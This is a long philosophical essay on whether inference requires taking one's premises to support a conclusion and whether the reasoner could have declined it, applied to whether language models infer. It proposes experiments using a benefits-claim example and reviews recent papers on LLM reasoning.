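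By 2018 Boghossian thought that an example from tennis solved the regress problem. A player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention guides his strokes, although he has no time to work out what it requires. Smithies replies that the player does make an inference. He hits a backhand because he believes that the ball is coming to his left, and this belief combines with his conditional intention as the premises of a modus ponens combine. The inference is too fast to be conscious, but Smithies thinks that people often infer unconsciously. Boghossian could answer that this is not an inference because the player doesn't take one thing to support another. But he would need independent grounds for that answer, since the dispute is about whether inference requires taking.

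Wright's more damaging point starts from a possibility he had already allowed, that a general state might guide a thinker without any further inference. If so, he argued, some rational transitions do not need taking, and it is no longer clear why inference should need it. So if the example of the tennis player shows that the regress can stop, it also weakens the reason for thinking that the taking condition applies to inference. Boghossian's best answer is that without taking we could not distinguish inference from association, so his defense depends heavily on the example of the depressive.

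### Inference without taking

Smithies thinks the depressive's case proves less than it seems to. The man presumably believed all along that the world is full of suffering, and the thought of having fun only reminds him of this. That would explain why he is not inferring. Boghossian sets no limit in advance on how badly people can reason, so Smithies asks why the man would not simply be making a bizarrely irrational inference if the thought instead gave him a new belief.

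Smithies then adds a taking state to the example. Suppose the depressive takes his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering. If this state causes him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain, he has not inferred that he is. If it causes him, again by association, to believe that the world is full of suffering, he has not inferred that either, although he believes it because he takes his premise to support it. So taking does not turn an association into an inference. Boghossian could say that the state does not cause the belief in the right way, but his opponents can say the same about the original depressive. The example shows that inference requires more than one thought directly causing another because of its content, but it does not show that the missing element is taking.

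On Wright's *Simple Proposal*, a thinker infers a conclusion when she accepts the premises and comes to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them. She need not also judge that the premises support the conclusion. Wright compares this with a woman who goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. Her desire and belief explain why she goes, and she need not also think of them as good reasons for going or consult a rule telling her to do what will satisfy her desires. If someone constantly failed to act in line with such a rule, we would have no grounds for saying what she believed or wanted. Wright thinks basic rules of inference are related to belief in the same way.

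Wright concedes that this comparison does not cover people who regularly reason badly. A caseworker might know that savings over the limit rule an applicant out, find that this applicant's savings are under it and conclude that he is eligible, forgetting that something else, such as living abroad, might rule him out. She has made an inference, but nobody has to reason like that to have beliefs at all. The Simple Proposal also relies on the phrase "for the reason that", a notion that accounts of the basing relation have failed to define. Wright admits this too, and says that it is the real difficulty.

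Another objection is that the taking condition demands too much of ordinary thinkers. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she could know it without inferring it. Yet she presumably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian conjectures that children acquire this concept at three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. He is reluctant to rest much on claims about minds that we understand poorly, which is reasonable, but he should be equally cautious about excluding animals.

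Adults raise a similar problem. You might go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wake up knowing that she will cancel tomorrow's bike ride. In work that Smithies quotes, Boghossian suggests that such knowledge comes from a sudden intuition, which your earlier beliefs cause but do not justify. Smithies answers that you would not know this if you had not already known about the forecast and your friend. Your earlier knowledge therefore helps to justify the new belief as well as causing it, as we would expect if you had inferred it.

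McHugh and Way also reject the argument from agency. They agree that people infer with an aim, but they deny that acting with an aim always requires a belief that the act will serve it. If it did, they argue, every inference would depend on earlier practical reasoning, from the aim and that belief to the decision to infer. Practical reasoning also has an aim, so it would need earlier reasoning of its own, and so on. On their view, inference can be an activity without a taking state that directs it.

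### Hlobil's test

In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil proposes a different starting point. Suppose a caseworker says, "Her savings exceed the limit, so she is not eligible, but the first doesn't support the second." The caseworker seems to contradict herself. Hlobil claims that making an inference while judging it to be bad is either impossible or seriously irrational. He thinks the taking condition seems plausible only because of this oddity, and that an account of inference should have to explain the oddity rather than satisfy that condition.

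By this test, Boghossian's 2012 account is at best incomplete. If taking premises to support a conclusion consists in following a rule, Boghossian has to explain why nobody can rationally follow a rule they judge to be mistaken. He treats following a rule as a basic capacity, so he has no explanation.

McHugh and Way think the oddity doesn't require a taking state either. They compare it with "It will rain, but I have no reason to believe so", which is just as odd, simply because it is irrational to believe something one thinks one has no reason to believe. The explanation can't be that every belief comes with a second belief that one has a reason for the first, because the second would need a third. Similarly, it may simply be irrational to draw a conclusion that one judges to be unsupported. They accept, however, that an inference *commits* a thinker to the claim that her premises support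 her conclusion. She would be irrational to deny this claim or suspend judgement about it, but she need not have thought about it. This weaker condition explains the oddity without a regress, so Hlobil's test gives little support to the taking condition itself.

### What would count as evidence of tacit taking

Most everyday inferences are at level 1.5, where the thinker does not notice any taking state, that is, any state of taking her premises to support her conclusion. Boghossian thinks she has one tacitly. He gives the example of people with a new iPhone, who first learn explicit rules for unlocking it and soon unlock it while thinking about something else. If the phone does not respond, they try to recall the rule, and Boghossian infers that the rule had been guiding them all along. He also notes that "so" and "therefore" fit even the quickest inference, and he treats this as a further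 sign that the thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion. McHugh and Way think the words might just mark that she is inferring.

The comparison with the phone is imperfect, because its user learned the rule before the habit. Few people learned modus ponens that way. Smithies points out that someone may believe that premises support a conclusion only because, when she supposes them true, she finds herself disposed to draw it. Her disposition then explains her belief, whereas the taking condition requires her belief to explain her disposition. Smithies also sees a conflict between treating the taking as a tacit state and Boghossian's answer to the ingress regress, which relied on conscious intuitions. Such intuitions can justify a step, but a tacit state is presumably only a disposition to have one, and a disposition alone can't justify the step.

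Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, describes a more modest kind of tacit taking. He thinks Boghossian should not have required taking at the outset, but that reasoning about what to believe turns out to involve it. When someone answers "54" to "nine sixes", the answer seems right to her, and she is disposed to withdraw it if a check, such as subtracting 6 from 60, gives a different result. Someone who picks 54 at random has nothing to check. Broome says that being disposed to draw a conclusion, and to have this seem right, can count as implicitly taking the premises to support it, even without any thought about reasons. McHugh and Way doubt that this amounts to taking, since it may show only that she does not regard the step as a bad one.

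These proposals suggest what to look for in a person or a model. The easiest evidence to collect is the answer each gives when asked for a reason. Boghossian allows that a thinker's readiness to cite her premises might be very good evidence that they are her reasons, but he denies that it *makes* them her reasons, because a reason has to have helped cause the belief. This readiness is weaker evidence in a model, because training can reward a plausible explanation whatever produced the answer. It also doesn't show much if a model never writes "so she is not eligible, but that doesn't follow", since people rarely write such things in the texts it learned from.

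A better test is to change whether the premises support the conclusion without changing the premises themselves. Suppose a caseworker sees that an applicant pays £400 in cash into her account every Friday, and concludes that she has an undeclared job. He then learns that she collects the money for a neighbours' savings club. The deposits are still real, but they no longer suggest a job. If he inferred the job from the deposits, he should now reconsider. The depressive would go on thinking of suffering whatever he learned about fun. An experimenter could test a model the same way by adding a sentence about the club to the file. She would also need to add irrelevant sentences of similar length to other copies, to check that the answer doesn't change merely because the file did.

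A system that passed would be doing more than following a fixed association between deposits and undeclared jobs. Passing would not show that it had a taking state, because Wright's and Broome's accounts predict the same result. Evidence of taking would have to show that a separate assessment of support guides the conclusion. One could teach the caseworker to spot a fallacy in his colleagues' letters and see whether he then stopped committing it in his own quick decisions. In a network, researchers could look for an internal state that tracks whether premises support a conclusion, alter that state without changing how the network represents the premises, and see whether the conclusion changed.

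Finding a state in a network that assesses evidence would not settle whether the model infers, on Boghossian's account. The visual system may also contain such states, but he does not credit the person with its inferences, because the thinker herself, and not just one of her parts, must take the premises to support the conclusion. For people, one way to tell whether a state belongs to the thinker is to ask whether she can bring it to consciousness. If it is unclear whether a network is conscious of anything, we can't use this test to decide whether the state belongs to the model or only to a part of it.

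## Whether the reasoner could have declined the conclusion

Boghossian's argument against machines relies on the claim that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an inference only if she controlled it and could have inferred differently. That sounds reasonable for a caseworker with a doubtful file, but it is much less clear for someone reading a good proof.

Suppose a pupil has bet a friend £5 that some pair of odd numbers has an odd sum. The friend shows her a proof. Every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so she can write the pair as 2*m* + 1 and 2*n* + 1. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* + 2, which equals 2(*m* + *n* + 1) and is therefore even. The pupil follows each line and, although she wants the £5, now believes that the sum is always even. She has clearly inferred this, but she could not help believing it. Nor could she avoid the conclusion by giving up a premise,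 as Harman says people may do, because the proof assumes only simple algebra and the definition of an odd number.

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes objected to Descartes that if valid arguments prove something, we believe it "whether we want to or not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, 2024). Descartes treated all belief as an act of the will, but he seems to have thought that such an act can be free even when the clarity of an idea determines it. On that view, the pupil could believe the result freely even if she could not have withheld her belief.

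### Alston's argument

In 1988 the American philosopher William Alston gave an influential argument that people cannot believe things at will. He was attacking the idea that a belief is justified when a person's intellectual duties permit it. Nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do, so such duties make sense only if people have voluntary control over their beliefs. Alston invited his readers to try to believe that the United States was still a British colony, imagining a reward of $500 million for succeeding, and was sure that he couldn't do it himself.

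Alston then considered several kinds of control, which the philosophy course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011) sets out. People have *basic* control over raising an arm, which they simply do. They have *immediate* control over opening a door, which they do straight away by doing something else. They have at most *long-range* control over their weight, through repeated efforts over a considerable time. The pupil has no basic control over her belief about odd numbers. Checking the proof again would only confirm it, and people who look for more evidence are usually trying to find out whether something is true, not to acquire a belief they have already chosen. She could avoid mathematicians for a year or hire a hypnotist, but Alston thought such projects rarely work. He accepted that people influence their beliefs indirectly, for example by learning to be more critical of gossip.

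As the handout points out, someone who can't believe the opposite of a proposition might still be able to stop believing the proposition. Alston did not allow for this when he argued that people can't control their belief in an obvious truth because they would then have to be able to believe an obvious falsehood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danny Frederick thinks that people can stop holding any belief they are aware of by raising a gratuitous doubt. The pupil could tell herself that she may have misread a line, but the proof is so short that her doubt would probably last only until she read it again.

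Doubt is more useful in everyday reasoning. In an example by Brian Weatherson, Mark sees a juice carton in the fridge of his student house and concludes that there is juice. But his housemate has put the carton back empty. This happens often in the house, so Mark could have considered that possibility and not drawn the conclusion.

A reasoner has less of this freedom when the evidence is better. If inference required it, the pupil would not have inferred anything from her proof, though Mark would still have inferred that there was juice. But following a proof is as clear a case of inference as there is. So either inference doesn't require the ability to decline the conclusion, or that ability is something other than the ability to choose what to believe.

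Involuntary beliefs can be good or bad. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, give the example of a person who can't help believing that the lights are on, because she can see that they are. Her belief is clearly justified. Boghossian could accept this, however, because he separates the quality of a belief from the thinker's responsibility for it, and thinks control matters only to responsibility.

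### Where the control might lie

Boghossian requires inferring to be something "which you could have done differently, had you thought it desirable to do so". Whether the pupil meets this requirement depends on what "desirable" means. She already thought it desirable to reach the opposite conclusion, since it would have won her £5, and this didn't change what she concluded. But for Boghossian the aim of inferring is to work out what one has reason to believe, so "desirable" may mean desirable given that aim. If she had thought the second line contained a mistake, she would have had good reason to stop there, and presumably would have. She meets the requirement on this reading, even though she can't choose her belief.

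This is the better reading, but it makes the pupil's control depend on something she does not choose. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, imagines a creature with a built-in tendency to go straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. He says that a built-in step can be anything, because the thinker doesn't have to approve it, whereas an inference must be driven by her impression that the premises support the conclusion. The pupil has such an impression, but it came to her involuntarily, as Boghossian's own account of intuition would lead us to expect. If an involuntary impression can give her control over her inference, control does not require that she could have withheld her approval while everything looked the same to her. Boghossian can still object that a network has no impressions, or that its internal states do not belong to a thinker,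 but these objections differ from the complaint that the network could not have done otherwise.

The philosopher Mark Richard thinks reasoners exercise control after an inference has occurred. In a passage that Boghossian quotes, Richard compares a reasoner to a vice-president for quality control, who is responsible for what an assembly line produces although she doesn't assemble anything herself. Suppose a light won't go on, and it occurs to you that you probably pulled a wire out when you changed the bulb. You reached this thought quickly and automatically, without observing the process. But you can check whether the conclusion follows, and then keep it, reject the premise or suspend judgement. Richard thinks this is why it makes sense to hold you responsible for the result.

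Boghossian replies that being able to review a belief makes you responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning that led to it. You could review a belief that came to you by mere association in the same way. Reviewing a belief also requires asking whether it follows, which is explicit reasoning that you carry out yourself. So not all reasoning can be an automatic process that you inspect afterwards.

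Richard anticipates part of this reply. A student whose essay argues invalidly for a true conclusion loses marks for the argument, so we do seem to assess the process as well as its result. He adds that we hold adults responsible for the mechanisms behind their implicit biases, meaning that they ought to change those mechanisms if they can. Boghossian answers that this is true only of people who know they have a problem. A man who doesn't know he is colour-blind misjudges colours, but he isn't irrational. This answer is convincing about colour-blindness but less so about reasoning, because people can often find a bad step by going back over an argument, whereas they can't discover that they are colour-blind by looking harder at an object.

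The comparison with quality control has another weakness. A vice-president who wants a bonus can let faulty goods through or scrap good ones. The pupil can inspect her conclusion, but once she has found the proof sound, she can't reject it to win her bet. She controls the inspection, but she doesn't then decide whether to accept its result.

Hieronymi (2004) argues in *Controlling Attitudes* that we can't believe at will, but that we have two robust forms of agency over our beliefs. On her account, to believe that the sum is even is to have answered the question of whether it is even, so the pupil has no further decision to make about whether to believe it. She exercises *evaluative control* by settling that question. The prospect of £5 bears on whether it would be nice to believe that the sum is odd, but not on whether it is odd, so she can't use the money to settle the question. She can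 also act on her beliefs as she acts on other things, for instance by looking for evidence or hiring the hypnotist. Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, draws a similar contrast between voluntary control, which we exercise by choosing, and evaluative control, which we exercise by judging.

On this view, the pupil has settled the question, and her friend can ask her why she settled it that way, so her inability to resist the proof is not a lack of control. Kieran Setiya objected that Hieronymi's argument would also mean that people can't form intentions at will. Hieronymi accepts this consequence. A caseworker who thinks she has no reason to refuse a claim can't intend to refuse it just because someone would pay her to have that intention.

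It is harder to say how settling a question differs from merely ending up with an answer. A model that writes "not eligible" has produced an answer, whether or not it has settled the question. If settling a question only means reaching an answer because of considerations that bear on it, a network that compares the savings with the limit might do this. If the thinker must also reach the answer herself, in a way that a network can't, we need an account of that difference. The difference can't be the ability to have answered otherwise, since the pupil settled her question without it.

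### A Frankfurt case

Some actions are like the pupil's belief in this respect. Sharon Ryan imagines driving past a mother and child and asking herself whether to run them over. She could not run them over, even for a million dollars, yet she immediately decides not to and drives on freely.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a more general argument in 1969. Suppose Black wants Jones to do something and is watching him. If Jones showed any sign of deciding against it, Black would intervene and make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza later developed an account in which responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the act.

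A similar example can be constructed for inference. Suppose the pupil's teacher has secretly fitted her with a device. If she were about to remain unconvinced by the proof, the device would implant the belief that the sum is even. She follows the proof and is convinced, so the device does nothing. She was bound to end up with the belief, but she inferred it exactly as she would have without the device.

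Critics of Frankfurt's argument reply that his cases leave a small alternative. The pupil could have begun to doubt the proof, and the device would then have given her the belief without any inference. So she could have avoided *inferring* that the sum is even, but not believing it. The reply is fair, because the case shows that a person can infer a conclusion she was bound to reach, but not that she could infer it if she was also bound to reason as she did. The sceptic about machines would need to argue that inference requires this alternative and that models lack it.

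A benefits office could easily set up the same situation with software. Suppose it adds a filter that changes any approval to a refusal when the file shows savings above £16,000. The model refuses a claim from someone with £19,000, and the filter has nothing to change. The refusal was inevitable, but we can't tell from that how the model reached it. So a critic can't conclude from the inevitability alone that the model didn't infer its conclusion.

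### What "could have declined" may mean

The phrase has at least four meanings, which are easy to confuse when the reasoner is a machine:

- A different output was physically possible.
- The output varies between runs on the same input.
- The output would have differed if the ground had been absent, or if something had defeated it.
- The reasoner could have assessed the ground and found it wanting.

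Variation between runs does not show that any one run could have gone differently. Programs usually sample with *pseudo-random* numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. Two runs with different seeds may give different letters, but the seed determines what each run gives. Even when another outcome is physically possible, that is not enough for declining. A radioactive atom that decays at noon may really have been able not to decay then, but nobody would say that it could have declined to decay.

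An output can also depend on a ground that the system never assesses. A smoke alarm, for example, would not have gone off without smoke. A better alarm might stay silent when the oven is on, because ovens are a known source of harmless smoke. It still couldn't consider an explanation its designers had not foreseen, such as candles on a birthday cake.

Nobody knows whether it was physically possible for the pupil to remain unconvinced, and this doesn't seem to matter. If she could read the proof again for the first time, she would probably give the same answer. But her conclusion does depend on the reason for it. If the second number had been 2*n*, the sum would have been 2(*m* + *n*) + 1, and she would have concluded that it was odd. She can also assess a proof. Suppose her friend "proves" that 1 = 2 by assuming that *a* = *b* and later dividing both sides by *a* − *b*. If she notices that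 this is division by zero, she will reject the proof. She could have declined the proof about odd numbers only in the sense that she would have been able to find a fault in it if there had been one, and she can have this ability even if she is unable to resist a proof that has no faults.

### Seven refusals in ten

The difference between these meanings affects what an experiment can show. Suppose an investigator gives a model the file of the applicant with £19,000 and runs it ten times with ordinary sampling. It refuses the claim in seven runs and approves it in three. She then deletes the savings figure and runs the model twenty times, and it refuses only once.

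The company that sells the model might say that the three approvals prove it was free to decline. But the figure of £19,000 was in the file all ten times, so its presence can't explain why some runs ended in refusal and others in approval. The rate of seven in ten measures how random the output is at the chosen settings. Suppose for simplicity that the decision comes down to one token, with a probability of 0.7 for "refused" and 0.3 for "approved" at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of refusal rises to

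0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

and at 0.25 it is about 0.97. An engineer can therefore make approvals about ten times rarer by turning down a setting, without changing anything about how the network processes the savings. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, some of the approvals might follow from a consideration that came up only in those runs. The investigator would have to look for evidence of that, because the rate alone can't reveal it.

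The fall from seven in ten to one in twenty instead measures how far the refusal depends on the savings figure. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. There were eight refusals in thirty runs, and if the figure made no difference, seven or more of them would occur in the ten runs that included it only about once in 2,400 experiments. There is still some doubt about what the model was responding to, since a file with no savings figure is also incomplete. The investigator should therefore also try a figure of £12,000.

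Even if the refusals disappear at £12,000, she has not shown that the model can assess the ground. A smoke alarm would pass an equivalent test, and so would a network that had only learned to associate large savings with refusals.

### Putting objections to the model

In the case of the weekly cash deposits, the sentence about the savings club was a sound objection. To test whether the model assesses objections, the investigator should also try an unsound one and see whether the model tells the two apart. Suppose the office's rules, included in the model's instructions, disregard compensation payments but count money in every bank account. She adds one of two notes to the file, equally long and equally confident. Both conclude that the amount that counts is below the limit. The first says this is because £5,000 of the savings is a compensation payment, which is a sound objection because only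 £14,000 counts. The second says it is because £5,000 of the savings is in a second bank account, which is unsound because the full £19,000 still counts.

Three models might produce the following numbers of refusals in twenty runs (the figures are invented):

| | No objection | Sound objection | Unsound objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that gives way to any objection | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Model that ignores objections | 14 | 14 | 13 |
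| Model that tells them apart | 14 | 2 | 13 |

All three models refuse at the same rate before anyone objects, and all three might depend equally on the savings figure. If the investigator raised only a sound objection, they could not distinguish the model that assesses objections from the one that gives way to all of them.

To rule out that the model is just responding to the word "compensation", she should also rewrite the rules so that they count compensation but disregard second accounts. This swaps which note is sound without changing the wording of either, so a model that assesses the objections should reverse its pattern of answers. A harder version would use objections that no rule mentions. For instance, one note could say that the savings belong to someone else with the applicant's name, and the other that someone else with that name also has savings.

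Consistent success with unfamiliar objections would be good evidence that the model can assess this ground and reject it. *Attitudinal Control* similarly describes people's control over their beliefs as something they exercise when they revise a belief directly for reasons. Boghossian could still say that in a model the revision merely happens and nobody carries it out. Rik Peels thinks that responsibility for a belief depends on being able to influence it, for example by gathering evidence, so he might ask whether the model could also have telephoned the applicant.

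The investigator should read the letters as well as count the refusals. Suppose the model accepts that the compensation doesn't count but still refuses the claim, citing a missing document it had not mentioned before. It has assessed the objection correctly, but its refusal, like the prejudiced caseworker's, may never have been based on the savings.

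## Inference without agency, and whether learned models meet the thinner tests

Some philosophers would not be puzzled by the pupil who could not resist the proof about odd numbers. On their accounts, inference is a kind of transition between mental states, and it requires neither an act nor the power to refuse. Hilary Kornblith gave one of the broadest definitions in 2012, which covers all "transitions involving the interaction among representational states on the basis of their content". He counts the piping plover's behaviour as reasoning. The plover represents an animal as near its nest, and also as harmless. If these two states together lead it to stop faking a broken wing, because of what they represent, the bird has made an inference by this definition.

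Simpler behaviour may not qualify as inference. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), mention toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects and so help them hunt flies. If one such state is enough to make a toad strike, the toad has inferred nothing, because no two representations have interacted.

The definition is still broad. Boghossian's depressive meets it because his thought about suffering depends on the content of his thought about having fun. A network that had only learned to associate large savings with refusals might also meet it.

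### Bare and rich transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, object that Kornblith's definition also covers the early stages of vision, which follow rules but do not reason. They want a narrower category that psychologists could study, and they leave aside whether an inference justifies its conclusion. Their basic notion is the *bare inferential transition*, which has three conditions:

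1. Both thoughts are *discursive*, meaning that they have parts arranged as a sentence has.
2. The thinker's mental architecture contains a rule that leads from thoughts with the first structure to thoughts with the second.
3. Nothing else intervenes to produce the transition.

A rule can apply to the structure of thoughts only if they divide into meaningful parts the way a sentence does. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words and phrases that have meanings, while pieces such as "Bana" and "nas a" are nonsense. There is no right way to divide a photograph of a banana, since any piece still shows part of the scene.

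The rule must also be a logical one, such as modus ponens, which works for any subject matter. A system with a fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule, but one that works only for rain and streets. A caseworker whose mind has modus ponens as a rule will go from "her savings exceed the limit" and "if her savings exceed the limit, she is not eligible" to "she is not eligible", unless something such as a memory lapse interferes. She need not represent the rule anywhere, so it is never a further premise and the Tortoise's regress does not begin.

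This account fits less well with probabilistic inferences, such as the caseworker's step from weekly cash deposits to an undeclared job. For these, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on work by Noah Goodman and colleagues, who model such reasoning with sentence-like thoughts that contain probability operators. If no model of that kind succeeds, the account will cover deduction but miss much of everyday reasoning.

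A *rich inferential transition* is one that the thinker is also disposed to endorse. For example, she is disposed to think "her savings exceed the limit, *therefore* she is not eligible", which presents the first fact as support for the second. A logician who has come to believe that modus ponens is invalid would not endorse the bare transition, though her mind may still make it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a bare transition already involves implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion, and that endorsement makes this explicit.

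Neither kind has to be conscious, and neither is an intentional act. People can decide what to think about, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to imagine an undistracted, unimpaired person attending to *p* and *if p then q* and deciding not to conclude *q*. On their view, the pupil's proof is a normal case of inference. They do not say whether the thinker follows the rule or only some system inside her does, so Boghossian could still ask whose inference it is.

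### Inferences that nobody notices making

You are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously hear the front door open, but a minute later you find yourself believing that your flatmate is home. Association could explain this if she were usually the one who opened the door. But in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version, your nosy landlord opens it more often than she does, and you know he is abroad. Association should have made you think of him instead. Your belief makes sense only if you also used what you knew about his trip.

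They support such examples with an experiment that Carlo Reverberi and colleagues published in 2012. Subjects saw a conditional, "if *p* then *q*", for two and a half seconds, and then *p* for 50 milliseconds, with masking images before and after it so that it did not reach awareness. This made *q*, which follows by modus ponens, easier to process. When the hidden premise was *q* instead, it did not make *p* easier to process, although the conditional had put both ideas in the subjects' minds. Inferring *p* from *q* would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

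The difference between the two conditions favours a rule over a one-way link from *p* to *q* created by reading the conditional, because, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out, associations ideally run in both directions. The result doesn't show that anyone came to *believe* the conclusion, since people can process something more easily without accepting it. It is good evidence that people take some logical steps without awareness, and weaker evidence that they make whole inferences that way.

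In an older finding that does involve a change of attitude, people who endure harsh treatment to join a group tend to value it more than people who joined easily. Association predicts the opposite, because it would link the group with the unpleasantness. The usual explanation is that people who suffered to join unconsciously reason that only a fool would suffer for a worthless group, that they are not fools, and that the group must therefore be worthwhile. The effect disappears in people who already think they are stupid, as this explanation predicts, because they would not accept the premise that they are not fools.

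### Evidence or conditioning

These cases suggest that we can distinguish an inference from an association by whether it changes in response to evidence. If you learned that bananas are really red, and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But suppose a strange experiment has left you thinking of the sun's eventual explosion whenever you think of the American president. You can know perfectly well that the two are unconnected and still go on having the second thought. Only conditioning can break the link, either by repeatedly presenting each idea without the other (*extinction*) or by training a competing response (*counterconditioning*).

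An investigator might apply this to a language model by treating a correction in the prompt as evidence and further training as conditioning. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that the savings limit is £16,000, and it refuses the applicant with £19,000. The investigator adds the sentence "Since April the limit has been £25,000" to the prompt. If the model now approves the claim, a single statement has changed its conclusion, as evidence can change a person's. If it keeps refusing until its developers have trained it on thousands of approved claims with similar savings, the link between large savings and refusal looks more like an association. She would again need an irrelevant sentence as a control, such as one that gives £25,000 as the limit for some other benefit.

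Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument, which draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A sceptic might conclude that a language model has no beliefs, because its weights are fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from the prompt. For example, a model often does better at giving Marie Curie's nationality when the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They suggest that such learning changes a model's active representations, even though the ones stored in its weights stay the same.

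The comparison with people is strained in three ways. The first is that the correction doesn't last, because it overrode the old link without removing it. Someone who has learned the truth about bananas will still know it next week, but a model that starts a new conversation without the sentence about April will refuse the same claim again.

Training can also provide evidence, not just conditioning. Developers can train a model on a news article that announces and explains the new limit, and the model learns from it through the same kind of weight changes as it would from repetition. Conversely, a prompt can contain thirty approved claims and no explanation. It would be more informative to compare one relevant statement with many bare examples, both in the prompt and in training.

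The third difficulty is more serious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a transition is an association if extinction can weaken it. But enough training on suitable examples could presumably remove almost any disposition from a network, including a disposition to follow modus ponens. By that standard, almost everything a network does would be association. Retraining does seem more like brain surgery than like conditioning, but if so, we can't use it to identify which of a model's transitions are associations. That leaves only the other half of the test, which is whether the model responds to evidence.

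An investigator can make that half stricter by borrowing from Reverberi's experiment and giving a model conditionals with invented terms, such as "if a claim is dorved, it is plim". The investigator then measures how much "the claim is dorved" raises the probability of "plim", and how much "the claim is plim" raises the probability of "dorved". Equal rises would suggest association. A rise only in the first case, across many invented words and wordings, would be evidence of a rule that does not depend on the subject matter.

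### Whether models only appear to reason

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that current language models rely on learned associations and do not infer. The paper focuses on *abduction*, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Weak abduction only produces a plausible hypothesis, while strong abduction compares several and accepts the best.

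Floridi and colleagues give the example of a model asked why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, then adds that "based on your description" the battery is more likely. This reads like a mechanic's judgement, although the question described nothing except the cold. They say the model has learned this as a typical way to end such an answer. They think models systematically resemble human reasoners because people wrote the training text and filled it with their own explanations. In their view, models are "stochastic" at the core, meaning that they sample from learned probabilities, and are abductive only on the surface.

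They argue, in part, that a model doesn't check its hypotheses against the world. But they also adopt a standard division of scientific work, in which abduction supplies a hypothesis and other methods then test it. A mechanic who diagnoses a flat battery over the phone has made an inference before anyone opens the bonnet. So a model could have inferred its explanations even if it never tests them.

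The failures that follow small changes to a task are better evidence for their view. If a model solves a puzzle in one format and fails when the format changes, it probably learned the format. But Floridi and colleagues treat GPT-5.1 as the current model, and several of the studies they cite tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One could test the car example directly by telling the model in one run that a garage fitted and checked a new battery yesterday, and in another that the garage fitted new wipers. A model that compares explanations should drop the battery explanation only in the first run.

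Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reach the opposite conclusion about models that write out their steps before answering. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and say that this can be "purely behavioral". Children learn many skills by copying people who already have them, and adults often use a method without knowing why it works. Kempt and Lavie therefore count a model as reasoning if it imitates thinking aloud, uses what it has written, and detects and corrects an error. They think critics should stop calling such models "stochastic parrots", because a parrot can't learn from its own sentences.

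Kempt and Lavie concede that these models lack common sense and understanding, and that their reasoning is brittle. They also doubt that the written steps report a hidden process of symbolic reasoning. The two papers thus agree that models produce useful text that looks reasoned but do not understand it. They disagree mainly about whether "reasoning" refers to a kind of performance or to the process behind it.

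How a decision was reached matters to a refused applicant. The prejudiced caseworker can write a flawless step-by-step justification and even correct a slip in her arithmetic, although the savings did not lead her to refuse. By a purely behavioural standard, she has reasoned from the savings to the refusal. Kempt and Lavie's definition may be adequate for deciding whether a system can solve problems, but it can't be used to establish whether a particular answer rests on the reasons given with it.

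Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks researchers have not made clear what they are arguing about. One survey he examines defines reasoning as logical and systematic thinking, but then includes an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. He argues that the usual definitions do not fit what language models do. He describes a model as a *Markov kernel*, a function that takes the text so far and returns probabilities for the next token. Training makes those probabilities match the data but does not guarantee that they conform to logic.

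He proposes to measure how nearly they do. Let *x* be a text, *t*(*x*) a rewording that preserves its logic, and κ(· | *x*) the model's probabilities for what comes next. The model is approximately invariant if

V(κ(· | *x*), κ(· | *t*(*x*))) ≤ ε

where V is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives "refused" a probability of 0.90 and "approved" 0.10, and after a harmless rewording gives them 0.82 and 0.18. The distance is (0.08 + 0.08)/2 = 0.08. A second measure asks whether the model gives a conclusion that follows by a rule such as modus ponens a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

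These measures would make experiments easier to compare, but they do not show that models fail to reason. Højer says they would show only how stable a model's predictions are. His description of models as Markov processes does not show that models fail to reason either. The next state in such a process depends only on the present one, but a model can still use earlier text because its present state is all the text in its context window, including the applicant's whole file. The lack of guaranteed logical consistency is also a weak objection, because people's choices change with the wording, as shown in experiments by Tversky and Kahneman, from whom Højer takes the idea of invariance.

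He proposes replacing "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, because he thinks "inference" has no psychological connotations. It has many in philosophy, and a reader who knew Boghossian's work would take "the model infers" as a stronger claim than "the model reasons".

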